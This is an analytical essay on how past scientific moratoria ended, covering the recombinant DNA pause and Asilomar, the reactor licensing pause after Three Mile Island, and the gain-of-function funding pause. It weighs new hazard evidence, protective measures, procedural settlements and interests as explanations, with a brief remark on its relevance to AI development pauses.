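# Whether historical moratoria ended on new safety evidence or on procedural settlements

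## What a moratorium is and what can bring one to an end

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to a defined activity that is announced as temporary. It can be voluntary, a condition of funding, or legally binding. Since the 1970s scientists and governments have called several because they doubted that a technology was safe, and in the best-known cases they later let the work resume. People disagree about what had changed by then. The feared harm may have turned out smaller than expected, engineers may have found a way to guard against it, or the parties may only have agreed on who would review the work. A moratorium's exit criterion is the condition, stated or unstated, on which it is to end.

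Most of the evidence comes from three American cases. The oldest concerns recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources and usually copy inside a bacterium. In July 1974 eleven scientists on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that linked the DNA of animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself. The committee had no power to compel anyone. The halt lasted seven months, until 27 February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed on terms for resuming (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

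In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted after a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, then stopped granting operating licences. According to the NRC's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Three Mile Island*, the pause on fuel loading and low-power testing ended in February 1980, and the first full-power licence followed in August.

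Gain-of-function research here means research expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new federal money for such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and encouraged researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

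The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. People have proposed pauses in development, and some developers carried them out in 2026. Each pause needs a condition for ending it, and the older moratoria are the closest thing to a record of how such conditions work in practice.

### Evidence, protection and procedure

Suppose a café owner bars a customer's dog because it growled at a child, then lets it back in some weeks later. The dog's return alone doesn't show why the owner lifted the ban. The owner may have received *hazard evidence*, which is new knowledge of how likely or how severe the feared harm is. For example, a trainer may have watched the dog among children for several afternoons and reported that it growls but doesn't bite. The owner may instead have relied on a *protective measure*, a physical, biological or technical change that lowers the risk whether or not anyone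 understands the hazard. A muzzle would do this even if nobody had learned more about the dog's temper. Or the owner and customer may have reached a *procedural settlement*, an agreement on rules, a review process or an oversight body under which the activity may go on. They might agree that the dog can visit, unmuzzled and unexamined, when the manager is on duty and that the manager can send it out.

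A new physical safeguard is a third kind of reason to end a moratorium, distinct from new safety evidence and procedural settlements. Building a sealed laboratory, for example, does not show whether the bacteria inside could start an epidemic, but filtering the air that leaves it reduces the number of bacteria that escape, regardless of any agreement. Similarly, a better relief valve in a reactor makes one path to a melted core less likely without showing how many other paths there are.

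Moratoria that end on hazard evidence, a protective measure or a procedure leave people with different protection if the original fear was right. If work resumed on hazard evidence alone and that evidence was wrong, nothing protects people from the harm. If it resumed with a protective measure, their safety depends on how well the measure works. If it resumed with only a procedure, their safety depends on what the reviewers know and whether they are willing to refuse, and reviewers who know no more about the hazard than the applicants do may have little basis for refusing. Sorting moratoria into just evidence and procedure would miss these differences. It would also fix the verdict in advance, because nearly every reopening looks scientific if laboratories count as evidence and political if they count as procedure.

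Biologists call their main protective measure containment, which means keeping an organism from escaping or surviving outside the laboratory. Physical containment relies on facilities, while biological containment relies on weakened hosts and vectors (the pieces of DNA that carry a foreign gene into the host). The rules that the NIH issued in 1976 included a grade of weakened bacterium of which, on average, only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That figure bears on how likely harm is, but it counts as evidence about containment rather than hazard, because it describes how well the barrier works and not what the surviving bacterium would do to anyone who swallowed it. Hazard evidence, in the strict sense, is about the harm to expect if the barrier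 fails or was never there.

Hazard evidence is not always reassuring. At Three Mile Island, a minor mechanical failure, which the operators made worse, destroyed the reactor core. The nuclear industry and its regulators had treated a severe reactor accident as nearly incredible, and had assumed that a loss of coolant would most likely start with a break in a large pipe. Some of the evidence was better news, since the containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, according to the NRC history. Major hazard evidence therefore preceded and caused the reactor pause, whereas the 1974 committee acted on what its members called "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

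Real documents also mix the categories. The 1976 guidelines were a procedural settlement in that they were a set of rules, but much of what they required was physical or biological containment, such as airlocks, negative air pressure and weakened bacteria. How a document is classified should depend on what it changed in the laboratory, which its title may not show.

### Resumption and relaxation

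Resumption is the date from which people may again carry on the halted activity, even if under strict rules. Relaxation is a later loosening of those rules. The two can happen years apart and for different reasons.

Recombinant DNA best shows how the answer can depend on which date is taken as the moratorium's end. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had very little new knowledge of the hazard. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult, and gave this ignorance as the reason for caution. It proposed containment to match the estimated risk, which the NIH developed into detailed guidelines, released in June 1976. A revised version took effect in January 1979. It eased the containment required for experiments with *E. coli*, the gut bacterium most laboratories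 used, after no such experiment had produced harmful side effects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. By that account the revision looks evidential, though Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* casts doubt on this by putting "new evidence" in quotation marks, in a chapter subtitled "The Politics of Risk Assessment". Someone who dates the end to Asilomar can therefore say that the moratorium ended on rules, while someone who dates it to the revision nearly four years later can say that it ended on evidence, and they may both be right.

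The evidence might come second because some of it could only come from the resumed work. Philippe Kourilsky, in recollections of Asilomar quoted by Fredrickson, asked how anyone could find out the reality without experimenting and so taking some minimum of risk. This is a serious difficulty for any demand that evidence come first, but it does not apply to everything that was unknown in 1975. In the Asilomar statement, Berg and colleagues listed several gaps in knowledge, including how long ordinary laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, which can be studied without building any hazardous molecules.

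Activities under a moratorium seldom all resume on the same day. The scientists at Asilomar kept some experiments on hold, including the copying of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The NRC allowed low-power testing half a year before it issued a full-power licence. The gain-of-function pause ended in 2017 only for the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the pause stayed in force for other departments because none has issued the review policy needed to lift it. An account of a moratorium therefore has to specify which activity resumed and under which authority, or it may seem to contradict another account that dates a different event.

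Rules can also tighten after research resumes, as they did for gain-of-function research, a case that seemed closed in 2017. Under a government-wide policy dated 20 July 2026, federal agencies may not fund gain-of-function research that the government classes as "dangerous", although potential cases can still go through an enhanced review, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

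### Four questions for every case

Four questions keep these distinctions apart when one looks at a particular moratorium:

1. What exit condition did those who called the halt announce at the start?
2. What had anyone learned about the hazard by the day of resumption?
3. Which protections and which review bodies were new by then?
4. When, if ever, did someone answer the original question about the hazard?

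The announced condition for ending a moratorium shows what people thought they were waiting for. In their 1974 letter, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to hold off until the hazards "have been better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed" for preventing spread. On this wording, protective measures alone would be enough. Near the end of the letter, they asked scientists to wait until there had been attempts to evaluate the hazards and some resolution of the outstanding questions. This version doesn't mention protective measures, and it requires only an attempt at evaluation and "some resolution". Whether Asilomar met the terms could therefore depend on which sentence a reader uses.

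The 2014 pause had a procedural condition from the start: it would last until a deliberative process led to a new federal policy. The U.S. Government hoped to complete that process in less than a year. Officials did end the pause with a new policy, as they had said they would, but two years later than they had hoped. Anyone who thinks a pause on such research shouldn't end this way is objecting to the condition itself, and should have done so in 2014. A moratorium can also simply be set to end on a given date. In January 2012, a group of 39 influenza researchers halted work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals for a planned 60 days. Epstein records that they ended the halt after a year.

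Only what people knew by the day work resumed can count as a reason for ending a moratorium. According to the National Library of Medicine, experience within a few years of the 1976 guidelines had shown the dangers of recombinant DNA to be minimal. That may well be true, but that experience was not available to anyone deciding in February 1975. A study that somebody had commissioned or finished by the day of resumption counts as safety evidence only for what it found about the hazard, which may be little, and its existence counts as procedure.

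Protections need a similar check on dates, because some were new when work resumed, some had existed for years, and some were still promises. The participants at Asilomar placed great hopes in specially weakened bacteria and vectors, but expected them "in the near future", so these should not be listed as protections in place in February 1975. Review bodies need a different test: whether they can stop anything. Under the framework that ended the 2014 pause, a department-level panel had to review certain proposals before the NIH could fund them. Whether that made anyone safer depends on which proposals reached the panel and what it did with them.

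Moratoria often end before the safety question is settled. On the usual account, the answer for recombinant DNA came after the work had resumed. For gain-of-function research, people were still arguing about the balance of risk and benefit when funding resumed. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quoted a critic who was not persuaded that the work's potential benefit exceeded its potential harm. Reassuring evidence that arrives later does not show that the decision to resume was sound, because the people who made it did not have that evidence.

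Answers to all four questions would show what had changed by a given day, but they would not by themselves show why anyone acted, because many things change shortly before a pause ends. The first plant to get a licence after Three Mile Island was Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee, in February 1980. Its owner, the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, had been in a dispute with the NRC over its standing as a federal agency, and the NRC had told it that no licence could follow until they settled the matter. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #89*, the Authority gave in that January and paid a $29,000 fine for another of its plants. The payment removed an obstacle for that one plant, but it does not explain why the national licensing pause ended.

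## Four explanations of why the pauses ended

People who have studied the same pause disagree about why it ended. Some point to the completion of a review process, others to reassuring results. A third group thinks that scientists, firms and governments wanted the work to go on and found reasons for it. A fourth view is that the rules themselves made the work safe enough to resume before anyone understood the hazard. Most of the argument concerns recombinant DNA, and *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) says this may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory. Explanations developed for that case may fit reactors or viruses badly, so it helps to state them in general terms first.

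### Procedure

According to the procedural explanation, a pause that needs an official decision tends to end once there is a process to announce, however little anyone has learned about the hazard. Suppose an official has to announce by the end of the year whether a pause can end. She can check that a committee has members, published rules and the power to turn down an application. If nobody yet knows whether a modified bacterium could start an epidemic, she cannot check that or promise an answer by a given date. Anyone who later asks why she let the work resume will also find the committee easier to verify than a judgement about bacteria.

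The requests Berg's committee made in July 1974 fit this account. Fredrickson records that, besides the halt, the committee asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards, develop procedures to minimise them and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975, and a meeting, unlike a discovery, can be scheduled. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled that one goal of the moratorium was to provide time for that meeting. When it opened at Asilomar, the virologist David Baltimore told participants that the organisers expected to present a summary statement with general guidelines on the last morning, and that if they could not agree there was no one else to turn to. So before the first speaker had presented any results, the organisers already expected the conference to produce rules.

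Some more general work also supports the procedural explanation. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), a chapter in a book on how scientific controversies end, distinguishes disputes that are finally resolved from those that end without resolution or truth. The procedural explanation depends on this distinction, because it holds that a pause can end while people still disagree about the danger. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, suggests why such an ending might satisfy people. It says political scientists commonly believe that a good decision-making process is the best guarantee of good policy. Neither work claims that pauses generally end this way, so the explanation rests mainly on the histories of particular cases.

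Almost any decision to resume would come with new rules. An official convinced by the evidence would probably still write some, if only to reassure the public, so finding a new process at the end of a pause does not show that the process ended it. A better test would compare two bodies with the same evidence and different procedures. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research comes close, since it ended only for the one department that had adopted a review policy. All the departments could read the same studies, so differences in evidence are unlikely to explain this. But departments that funded little of the work may also have had little reason to write a policy, in which case their interests would also explain why the pause ended for only one of them.

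### Learning

Many scientists who had called for the pause on recombinant DNA later explained its end more simply, saying that they had been afraid because they were ignorant and that their fears eased as results came in. Paul Berg led the 1974 committee, and Maxine Singer co-chaired the 1973 conference whose participants first asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Looking back after twenty years, they wrote that the guidelines were strict at first but allowed for "timely relaxation as knowledge about the modified organisms accumulated". By 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most such work was free of regulation. Berg and Singer recommended the same approach for other hazards, since some regulators act only after a dramatic harm and others keep strict rules long after they know the risk is minimal.

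This knowledge came partly from the clean record and partly from discoveries about nature. Some people had feared that moving DNA between species would breach natural barriers and disturb evolution. According to Berg and Singer, that fear largely disappeared when researchers found that such exchanges happen in nature. A clean record could be due to luck or good containment, but this finding is evidence about the hazard itself. It does not show that every artificial combination is harmless.

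Learning is most convincing as an explanation where the fear is specific enough to check. Fredrickson gives the example of a January 1973 meeting where about 100 scientists discussed whether the viruses in their laboratories could cause cancer in people. One of these, the monkey virus SV40, caused tumours in hamsters and had accidentally contaminated some early polio vaccine. Several million people had received that vaccine, and the available information did not suggest any change in the rate or types of cancer among them. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who had been reluctant to send out samples of his own viruses, recalled feeling less concerned after the meeting. This was direct evidence about the feared harm, but the meeting took place eighteen months before the moratorium began, so it cannot explain why the moratorium ended.

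Berg and Singer concede that when the Asilomar conference decided that research should proceed, there were "few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment". This is the main weakness of their account, because learning could then explain why restrictions were later relaxed without explaining why research resumed. Expert judgement did not settle the matter in 1975 either, though a defender of the account might count it as a kind of knowledge, since specialists drew on long experience of bacteria and viruses. Berg and Singer say that those who saw no risk at all relied on "their intuition and expertise" and turned out to be right, but other scientists were certain that the research risked disaster.

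### Interests

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, does not think learning explains even the relaxation. In her view, people settled the issues through "the exertion of social interests" without resolving the technical problems. She means the interests of national governments, transnational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and sections of the public.

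In *Molecular Politics*, which covers American and British policy from 1972 to 1982, Wright starts from the scientific uncertainty that persisted throughout the decade. Someone who does not know whether a hazard is serious can reasonably favour strict rules or loose ones, so the science could not determine policy. Yet both countries moved from strict controls in the mid-1970s to very few by the early 1980s. Wright therefore looks for the cause of the change in the groups that wanted it. On this view, evidence serves mainly to justify a decision that powerful groups already favour.

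Wright's inference from uncertainty to interests is open to question, because uncertainty can shrink without disappearing. If regulators at first had no idea how likely an epidemic was and later thought it very unlikely, they would have a reason to loosen the rules even if they still could not rule it out. Wright therefore has to show that the new evidence was too weak to justify the change. Whether it was depends on what happened at the scientific meetings of 1977 and 1978.

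Her comparison of the two countries gives her a stronger argument. Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and the American committees had no equivalent. According to Wright, British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, then the two converged as pressure for deregulation and worry about international competition overcame the unionists' reservations. Scientists in both countries could read the same journals, so a difference in evidence does not easily explain the difference in policy.

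Interests can work this way without anyone lying about the danger. Wright draws on critics of pluralism, the theory that power in a democracy is spread among many competing groups. These critics pointed out that a group can also exercise power by keeping some questions from coming up. She combines this with the philosopher Michel Foucault's work on how accepted ways of talking about a subject give some people authority over it. On her reading, participants at Asilomar treated the hazard as a technical problem and assumed that biomedical researchers should be central to solving it.

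The scientists' own recollections partly support her account. Berg (2004), in an article also titled *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the participants "had a stake in having the science move forward" and did not want others to set the rules. He defended the conference's narrow agenda, arguing that biological warfare and the ethics of gene therapy were distant questions in 1975, while the health risk was immediate. Commerce and fear of legislation, however, came mostly later. Members of Congress proposed sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, according to Morone and Woodhouse, and Wright places the technology's entry into business between 1976 and 1979. Both therefore fit the relaxation better than the resumption. The scientists' careers and their wish to govern themselves are likelier motives for the resumption.

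Morone and Woodhouse think that self-interest played some part but is not a sufficient explanation. They report the critics' charge that scientists voiced their doubts freely until outsiders threatened to regulate them, and then closed ranks. The critics added that the NIH both funded and regulated the research, so grant applicants had reason not to antagonise it. Morone and Woodhouse reply that a scientist can also make a career by overturning the mainstream view, and that experts fought openly over reactor safety even though the Atomic Energy Commission both funded and regulated nuclear research. The reactor comparison is not quite fair to the critics, because strict reactor rules mostly burdened industry, whereas strict rules on recombinant DNA would have burdened the scientists giving the advice.

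Another problem is that somebody nearly always gains from the outcome. The scientists who wanted to resume in 1975 included those who had called the halt in 1974, and their interest in doing experiments was the same in both years. Interests can explain the ending only in combination with something that changed, such as the growing disadvantages of waiting or a new threat of outside control.

### Procedure as protection

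Morone and Woodhouse begin their own explanation with how people usually manage complicated problems, which is to try something, see what goes wrong and correct it. This is too dangerous when the first mistake could be a catastrophe, but people also cannot foresee every mistake. Their solution is to limit the harm that mistakes can do, and then learn from them. The café owner in the earlier example could safely learn how the dog behaves by muzzling it and watching it among the children for a month.

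The NIH guidelines of 1976 banned six classes of experiment, including any that used more than ten litres of culture or deliberately released modified organisms. For the rest, they required more containment as the potential hazard increased. Regulators had to estimate the worst a bacterium could do and keep that within bounds, which Morone and Woodhouse consider more manageable than foreseeing every way it might escape. With the barriers in place, researchers could test the hazard, and the NIH revised the rules in 1978, 1980, 1981 and 1982, each time allowing more experiments at lower levels of containment.

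If this is right, the choice between evidence and procedure is partly a false one, because the same rules protected people and let researchers gather evidence safely. It is only partly false because the effect of the rules depends on what they require. A committee that reads applications without requiring any barrier does little to protect people or to make gathering evidence safe. Matching precautions to estimated risk also requires an estimate, and in 1975 nobody had good grounds for one. Morone and Woodhouse's answer is to assume the worst and leave the burden of proof with those who want to do the work. A mistaken estimate would then be more likely to restrict researchers needlessly than to harm other people's health.

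Designers of early American nuclear reactors meant the containment building to withstand the worst accident they thought credible. For reactors built after 1966, regulators no longer assumed the building would hold, and they relied more on preventing accidents, which required anticipating their causes. Estimates of accident risk also couldn't be tested directly. In 1975 a government-sponsored study led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen put the chance of the worst plausible accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society objected that the uncertainties were substantial, and experts were still arguing about the study ten years later. Morone and Woodhouse think these difficulties explain why reactor rules became stricter while the rules for recombinant DNA were loosened.

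Morone and Woodhouse make a better case that the strategy was sensible than they do for why anyone adopted it. They say the strategy would have suited the problem even if the critics were right that the scientists were biased. Someone could therefore accept both Wright's account of the motives and Morone and Woodhouse's defence of the result.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations lead to different expectations about when a pause ends, who decides, and what happens if bad news arrives after resumption.

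| Explanation | When the pause ends | Who decides | If bad news arrives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | When a review body or a set of rules is ready, whatever researchers have found | Officials and funders who can set up a review | The review body deals with it case by case, and the pause does not return |
| Learning | After reassuring results, and sooner for the experiments that researchers have tested | Specialists who can judge the results | Rules tighten as readily as good news would loosen them |
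| Interests | When waiting becomes costly to powerful groups, or outsiders threaten to take control | The groups with most at stake, or a body they influence | Regulators discount it unless a powerful group takes it up |
| Procedure as protection | When precautions can hold the worst plausible accident; rules ease later, after tests | Experts who design the precautions and an authority that can enforce them | The precautions limit the harm while officials tighten the rules |

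Timing is the easiest of these to check. If a pause ended before any reassuring results existed, learning did not end it. Timing cannot distinguish procedure from procedure as protection, because under both explanations work resumes when the rules are ready. Distinguishing them depends on what the rules required. Who decides is less useful than it seems. At Asilomar, the same molecular biologists were the specialists, wrote the rules and had careers that depended on the work, so their role fits any of the four explanations.

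The most revealing test of these explanations would be how regulators respond to worrying results. If learning drives policy, they should give a worrying result about as much weight as a reassuring one of the same quality. If interests drive policy, they will accept reassuring results quickly and ask for more proof of worrying ones. Under the procedural explanation, a worrying result gives them no reason to restore the pause, because the review body whose creation ended it still exists. Recombinant DNA never produced a disaster, so in that case we can only examine how regulators treated ambiguous results.

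### What would decide between them

Which explanation fits depends largely on what people knew about the hazard when work resumed. If they had good evidence that the harm was unlikely or mild, learning is enough to explain why the pause ended, and the new rules look like a formality. If they had little such evidence, learning can explain only why the rules were later relaxed, which leaves the other three explanations for why work resumed. Evidence about the barriers does not support the learning explanation, because it is not evidence about the hazard.

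A good safety record doesn't show that the procedures reduced the risk. If the organisms posed no risk, as Berg and Singer believe, the record would have been just as good without containment. One has to look instead at what the rules required people to do differently and whether they did it. For example, laboratory bacteria settle more easily in the gut of someone taking antibiotics. The NIH wrote guidelines on laboratory practice to guard against some dangers of this kind, but Morone and Woodhouse doubted that anyone could enforce them. By contrast, using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory protects people even when a worker ignores the rules.

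The remaining disagreement is over whether later evidence could have reversed the decision. In principle it could have, because the guidelines could be amended with experience, according to the National Library of Medicine, and the NIH could withhold money from the researchers it funded, who ran the vast majority of projects. Yet every revision up to 1982 loosened the rules, as one would expect if all the news was good, or if officials had stopped taking bad news seriously. The burden of proof had also shifted. In 1974 a plausible fear was enough to stop the work, but Morone and Woodhouse write that once tests suggested the bacteria were safe, critics had to produce evidence that the risks were as great as they claimed.

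Even regulators who are willing to reverse a decision may do so too late. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. The agency withdrew its approval quickly, but only after workers making the chemical at a Texas plant had fallen ill and the press had reported it. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. If a modified organism had spread outside the laboratory, restoring the pause would have stopped further experiments but not retrieved the organism.

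## What was known when recombinant DNA research resumed, 1974 to 1977

If new safety evidence ended the pause on recombinant DNA research, reassuring results must have existed by 27 February 1975. Berg's committee described what it was waiting for in the July 1974 letter that began the pause, and that description is a fair standard for judging what came later.

Berg and colleagues worried about *E. coli* because some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A foreign gene in a laboratory culture might therefore spread among people, animals and plants. The committee wanted colleagues to put off the two types of experiment in which this seemed most likely to do harm. Type 1 was work on toxins and drug resistance using plasmids, small rings of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. It included plasmids that combined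 resistances to useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature. Type 2 was work on animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Bacteria carrying DNA from tumour viruses might spread through a population and raise the rate of cancer. The committee asked only for careful thought about work with ordinary animal DNA, although it noted that many animal cells contain sequences also present in tumour viruses.

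The letter's condition for ending the pause could be met either by better evaluating the hazards or by developing adequate methods of preventing spread. A biologist with a bacterium that always died outside the flask could therefore meet it without knowing whether viral DNA in the gut causes cancer. The committee admitted that few experimental data existed and that the hazards to humans would be difficult to evaluate in theory and in practice, so requiring evaluation alone might have prolonged the pause indefinitely.

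The two halves of the condition are less independent than its wording suggests, because whether a barrier is adequate depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A barrier that lets through one bacterium in a million may be good enough for a gene that makes a harmless protein, but not for one that could start an epidemic. Anyone who judges a barrier without evaluating the hazard must either guess at the harm or assume the worst.

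Berg and colleagues wanted the NIH's advisory committee to oversee a programme of experiments on the hazards. The NIH set up the committee on 7 October 1974, according to its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). But the committee did not meet until after the Asilomar conference, so the programme cannot have contributed to what was known when the pause ended.

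### Asilomar, 24 to 27 February 1975

Fredrickson reconstructed the conference from documents, the original tape recordings and interviews with participants. He was not neutral, since he became director of the NIH in 1975 and issued its recombinant DNA rules the next year, but much of what he records suggests that the scientists had not settled the safety question.

The most reassuring evidence came on the first day. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, and his colleague William Smith presented experiments on how K-12, the common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, fares in the human gut. They concluded that it carried a low risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. *Nature* published their two studies that June.

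This evidence addressed a central fear, and it existed before the pause ended. But it concerned how likely a foreign gene was to get from K-12 into a hardier bacterium, and had no bearing on what the gene would do there. It is therefore closer to evidence about a barrier, the weakness of the K-12 strain, than to evidence about a hazard.

It did not settle the matter for the people at the meeting either. In August 1974, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum setting out conditions under which he thought *E. coli* might be hazardous. A working group on plasmids, led by Richard Novick, had calculated how unlikely the K-12 strain was to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on these calculations properly. Experts did not dismiss that danger until a 1977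 meeting at Falmouth, where they used similar reasoning. Some of the later reassurance had therefore been written down by February 1975, but it seems to have played little part in the decision.

Anderson thought the conference poorly qualified. He asked for a show of hands from members of Novick's group who had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. A few months later he described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". Although Anderson had the best data, he did not vote as if it had decided the question. Despite his doubts about the conference, he voted for the final statement because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues and felt he could not be completely negative.

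On the second day James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the categorical restrictions that Novick's group wanted. Maxine Singer immediately asked what had changed in the last six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped to launch. Fredrickson records no answer. A new finding about the hazard would have been the obvious reply, but the silence is only weak evidence that Watson had none, because Fredrickson's source for the exchange is a journalist's book. Watson had been more cautious at the January 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, where he objected when a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer.

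That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on biological containment. The idea was not quite new, but his enthusiasm prompted others to work on it. Specialists in lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, stayed up late and by morning had designed a safer vector. The design is probably the best answer to Singer's question, although no one had built the vector yet.

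The virologists' working group, which included Bishop, Jackson and colleagues (1975), wrote in *Preparation and Use of Recombinant Molecules Involving Animal Virus Genomes* that the hazards were difficult to assess and might be real. They agreed that biologists needed safer vectors, but thought most of the work could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. They left for later questions such as whether plasmids pass between strains in the gut and what recombinant DNA does when injected into an animal.

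Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist, would not sign. In a one-page minority report, he asked that nobody join animal-virus DNA to other DNA until safer vectors had been developed, and then only in laboratories equipped for moderate risk. His own experience gave him reason to distrust voluntary precautions. He had made hybrids of two animal viruses, which the NIH shared with outside researchers if they signed a memorandum of understanding about precautions. Several of them then failed to honour it. In a letter, Lewis complained that members of the National Academy of Sciences committee had not supported such voluntary limits, and warned that they were ensuring the regulation they seemed to oppose.

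A day later the group had moved most of the way towards his position. All eight members signed an amended report that called both physical and biological containment desirable when viral DNA was put into bacteria. The organisers went further in the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* (1975), which they wrote on the last night. It limited moderate-risk experiments, including most that joined viral DNA to plasmids, to vectors designed for safety, which were "currently being designed". Purified fragments from harmless regions of viral DNA could go into existing vectors, but a biologist who followed the statement could not yet do other type 2 experiments in bacteria when the pause ended. For those experiments, the organisers had in effect replaced the either-or condition of 1974 with a single condition, that the safer vectors be available.

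Before the vote, the participants also heard what might happen if they failed to agree. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one speaker suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their experiments. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish what they had begun. An activist group, Science for the People, had asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say, but the conference never formally discussed it. The participants were therefore aware of the threat of outside control before they voted, as the interests explanation requires, though there was not yet a bill in Congress to impose it.

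On the last morning Brenner pressed for a decision with a motion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Participants raised their hands, and Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. They then argued for hours about the containment of particular experiments. At lunchtime Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote, and only four or five people opposed it.

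Those who raised their hands were opposing the recommendations, not voting to prolong the pause. Of the five opponents Fredrickson names, Watson had wanted fewer rules, Joshua Lederberg had warned that the recommendations might become legislation, and Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The other two, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, worked on lambda and had an interest in how the rules treated it. The participants had spent days arguing about how to resume research and had hardly discussed whether they knew enough to do so.

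The organisers ended the *Provisional Statement* with six unanswered questions. One was whether hybrids of viruses and plasmids can cause tumours in animals, which was the fear behind type 2. Others were whether bacteria can use the genes of animals and plants, and whether free DNA can infect either. The organisers listed these questions as open on the same day they ended the pause, so answers to them are unlikely to have been the reason it ended. On 28 February the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

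### The circularity problem

Many participants thought they could not have had the answers. A working group under Donald Brown considered what might happen if bacteria carried genes from animals and plants. A gene might make a toxic product, it might make the bacterium more virulent or able to live in new places, or the DNA might enter the cells of another organism. But as Fredrickson describes, the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments the group wanted to restrict. For example, to find out whether a plasmid with tumour-virus DNA causes tumours, somebody has to build the plasmid and give it to an animal.

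Of the six open questions in the *Provisional Statement*, however, only the one about tumours required a deferred experiment. The question of whether bacteria can use foreign genes required one only for viral genes. Toad DNA had already been put into *E. coli* by the time the 1974 letter appeared, and the letter asked colleagues only to think carefully before doing more such work. Without recombining any DNA, researchers could test whether free DNA infects animals, and they could use harmless bacteria to develop ways of detecting escaped ones. The studies by Anderson and Smith show how much could be learned about the gut without recombinant DNA. The need for deferred experiments therefore explains why the pause could not end with a full answer, but not why it ended with so few partial ones. There were so few because the pause was short and because molecular biologists, who wanted the answers,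 were not the people who usually studied bacteria in the gut.

Scientists could get evidence about the risks in two ways. A few supervised researchers could do the experiment thought most dangerous in the most secure laboratory available, while everyone else waited for the result. The programme proposed in the 1974 letter might have worked like this, and the NIH later did something similar with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The participants at Asilomar chose the other way, which was for everyone to resume at once with containment matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to relax it as results came in.

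Both approaches carried some risk, but graded resumption exposed more people to it. If the fear had been right, graded resumption would have given many organisms chances to escape from many laboratories, while using a single secure laboratory would have given one organism one chance. But secure laboratories were scarce in 1975, and waiting for one would have delayed a great deal of work that nobody thought especially dangerous. The organisers proposed to grade the work by estimating risks "perhaps subjectively at first" and improving the estimates later.

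### The NIH Guidelines of June 1976

The interim rules lasted sixteen months. The NIH committee produced a draft at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975, and most of the critics who wrote in thought it too lax. In December the committee chose among three versions, voting item by item. A second committee, with added members from law, ethics and consumer affairs, discussed the result in public in February 1976. The NIH director released the final Guidelines on 23 June.

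In its announcement that day, the National Institutes of Health (1976) still called the hazards "difficult to evaluate" and noted that the Asilomar statement would have permitted research under less strict conditions. The rules had therefore become stricter after resumption, although no accident had happened. This fits Morone and Woodhouse's account better than the idea that scientists simply gave themselves permission to continue, because officials who assume the worst can tighten precautions without waiting for evidence of harm.

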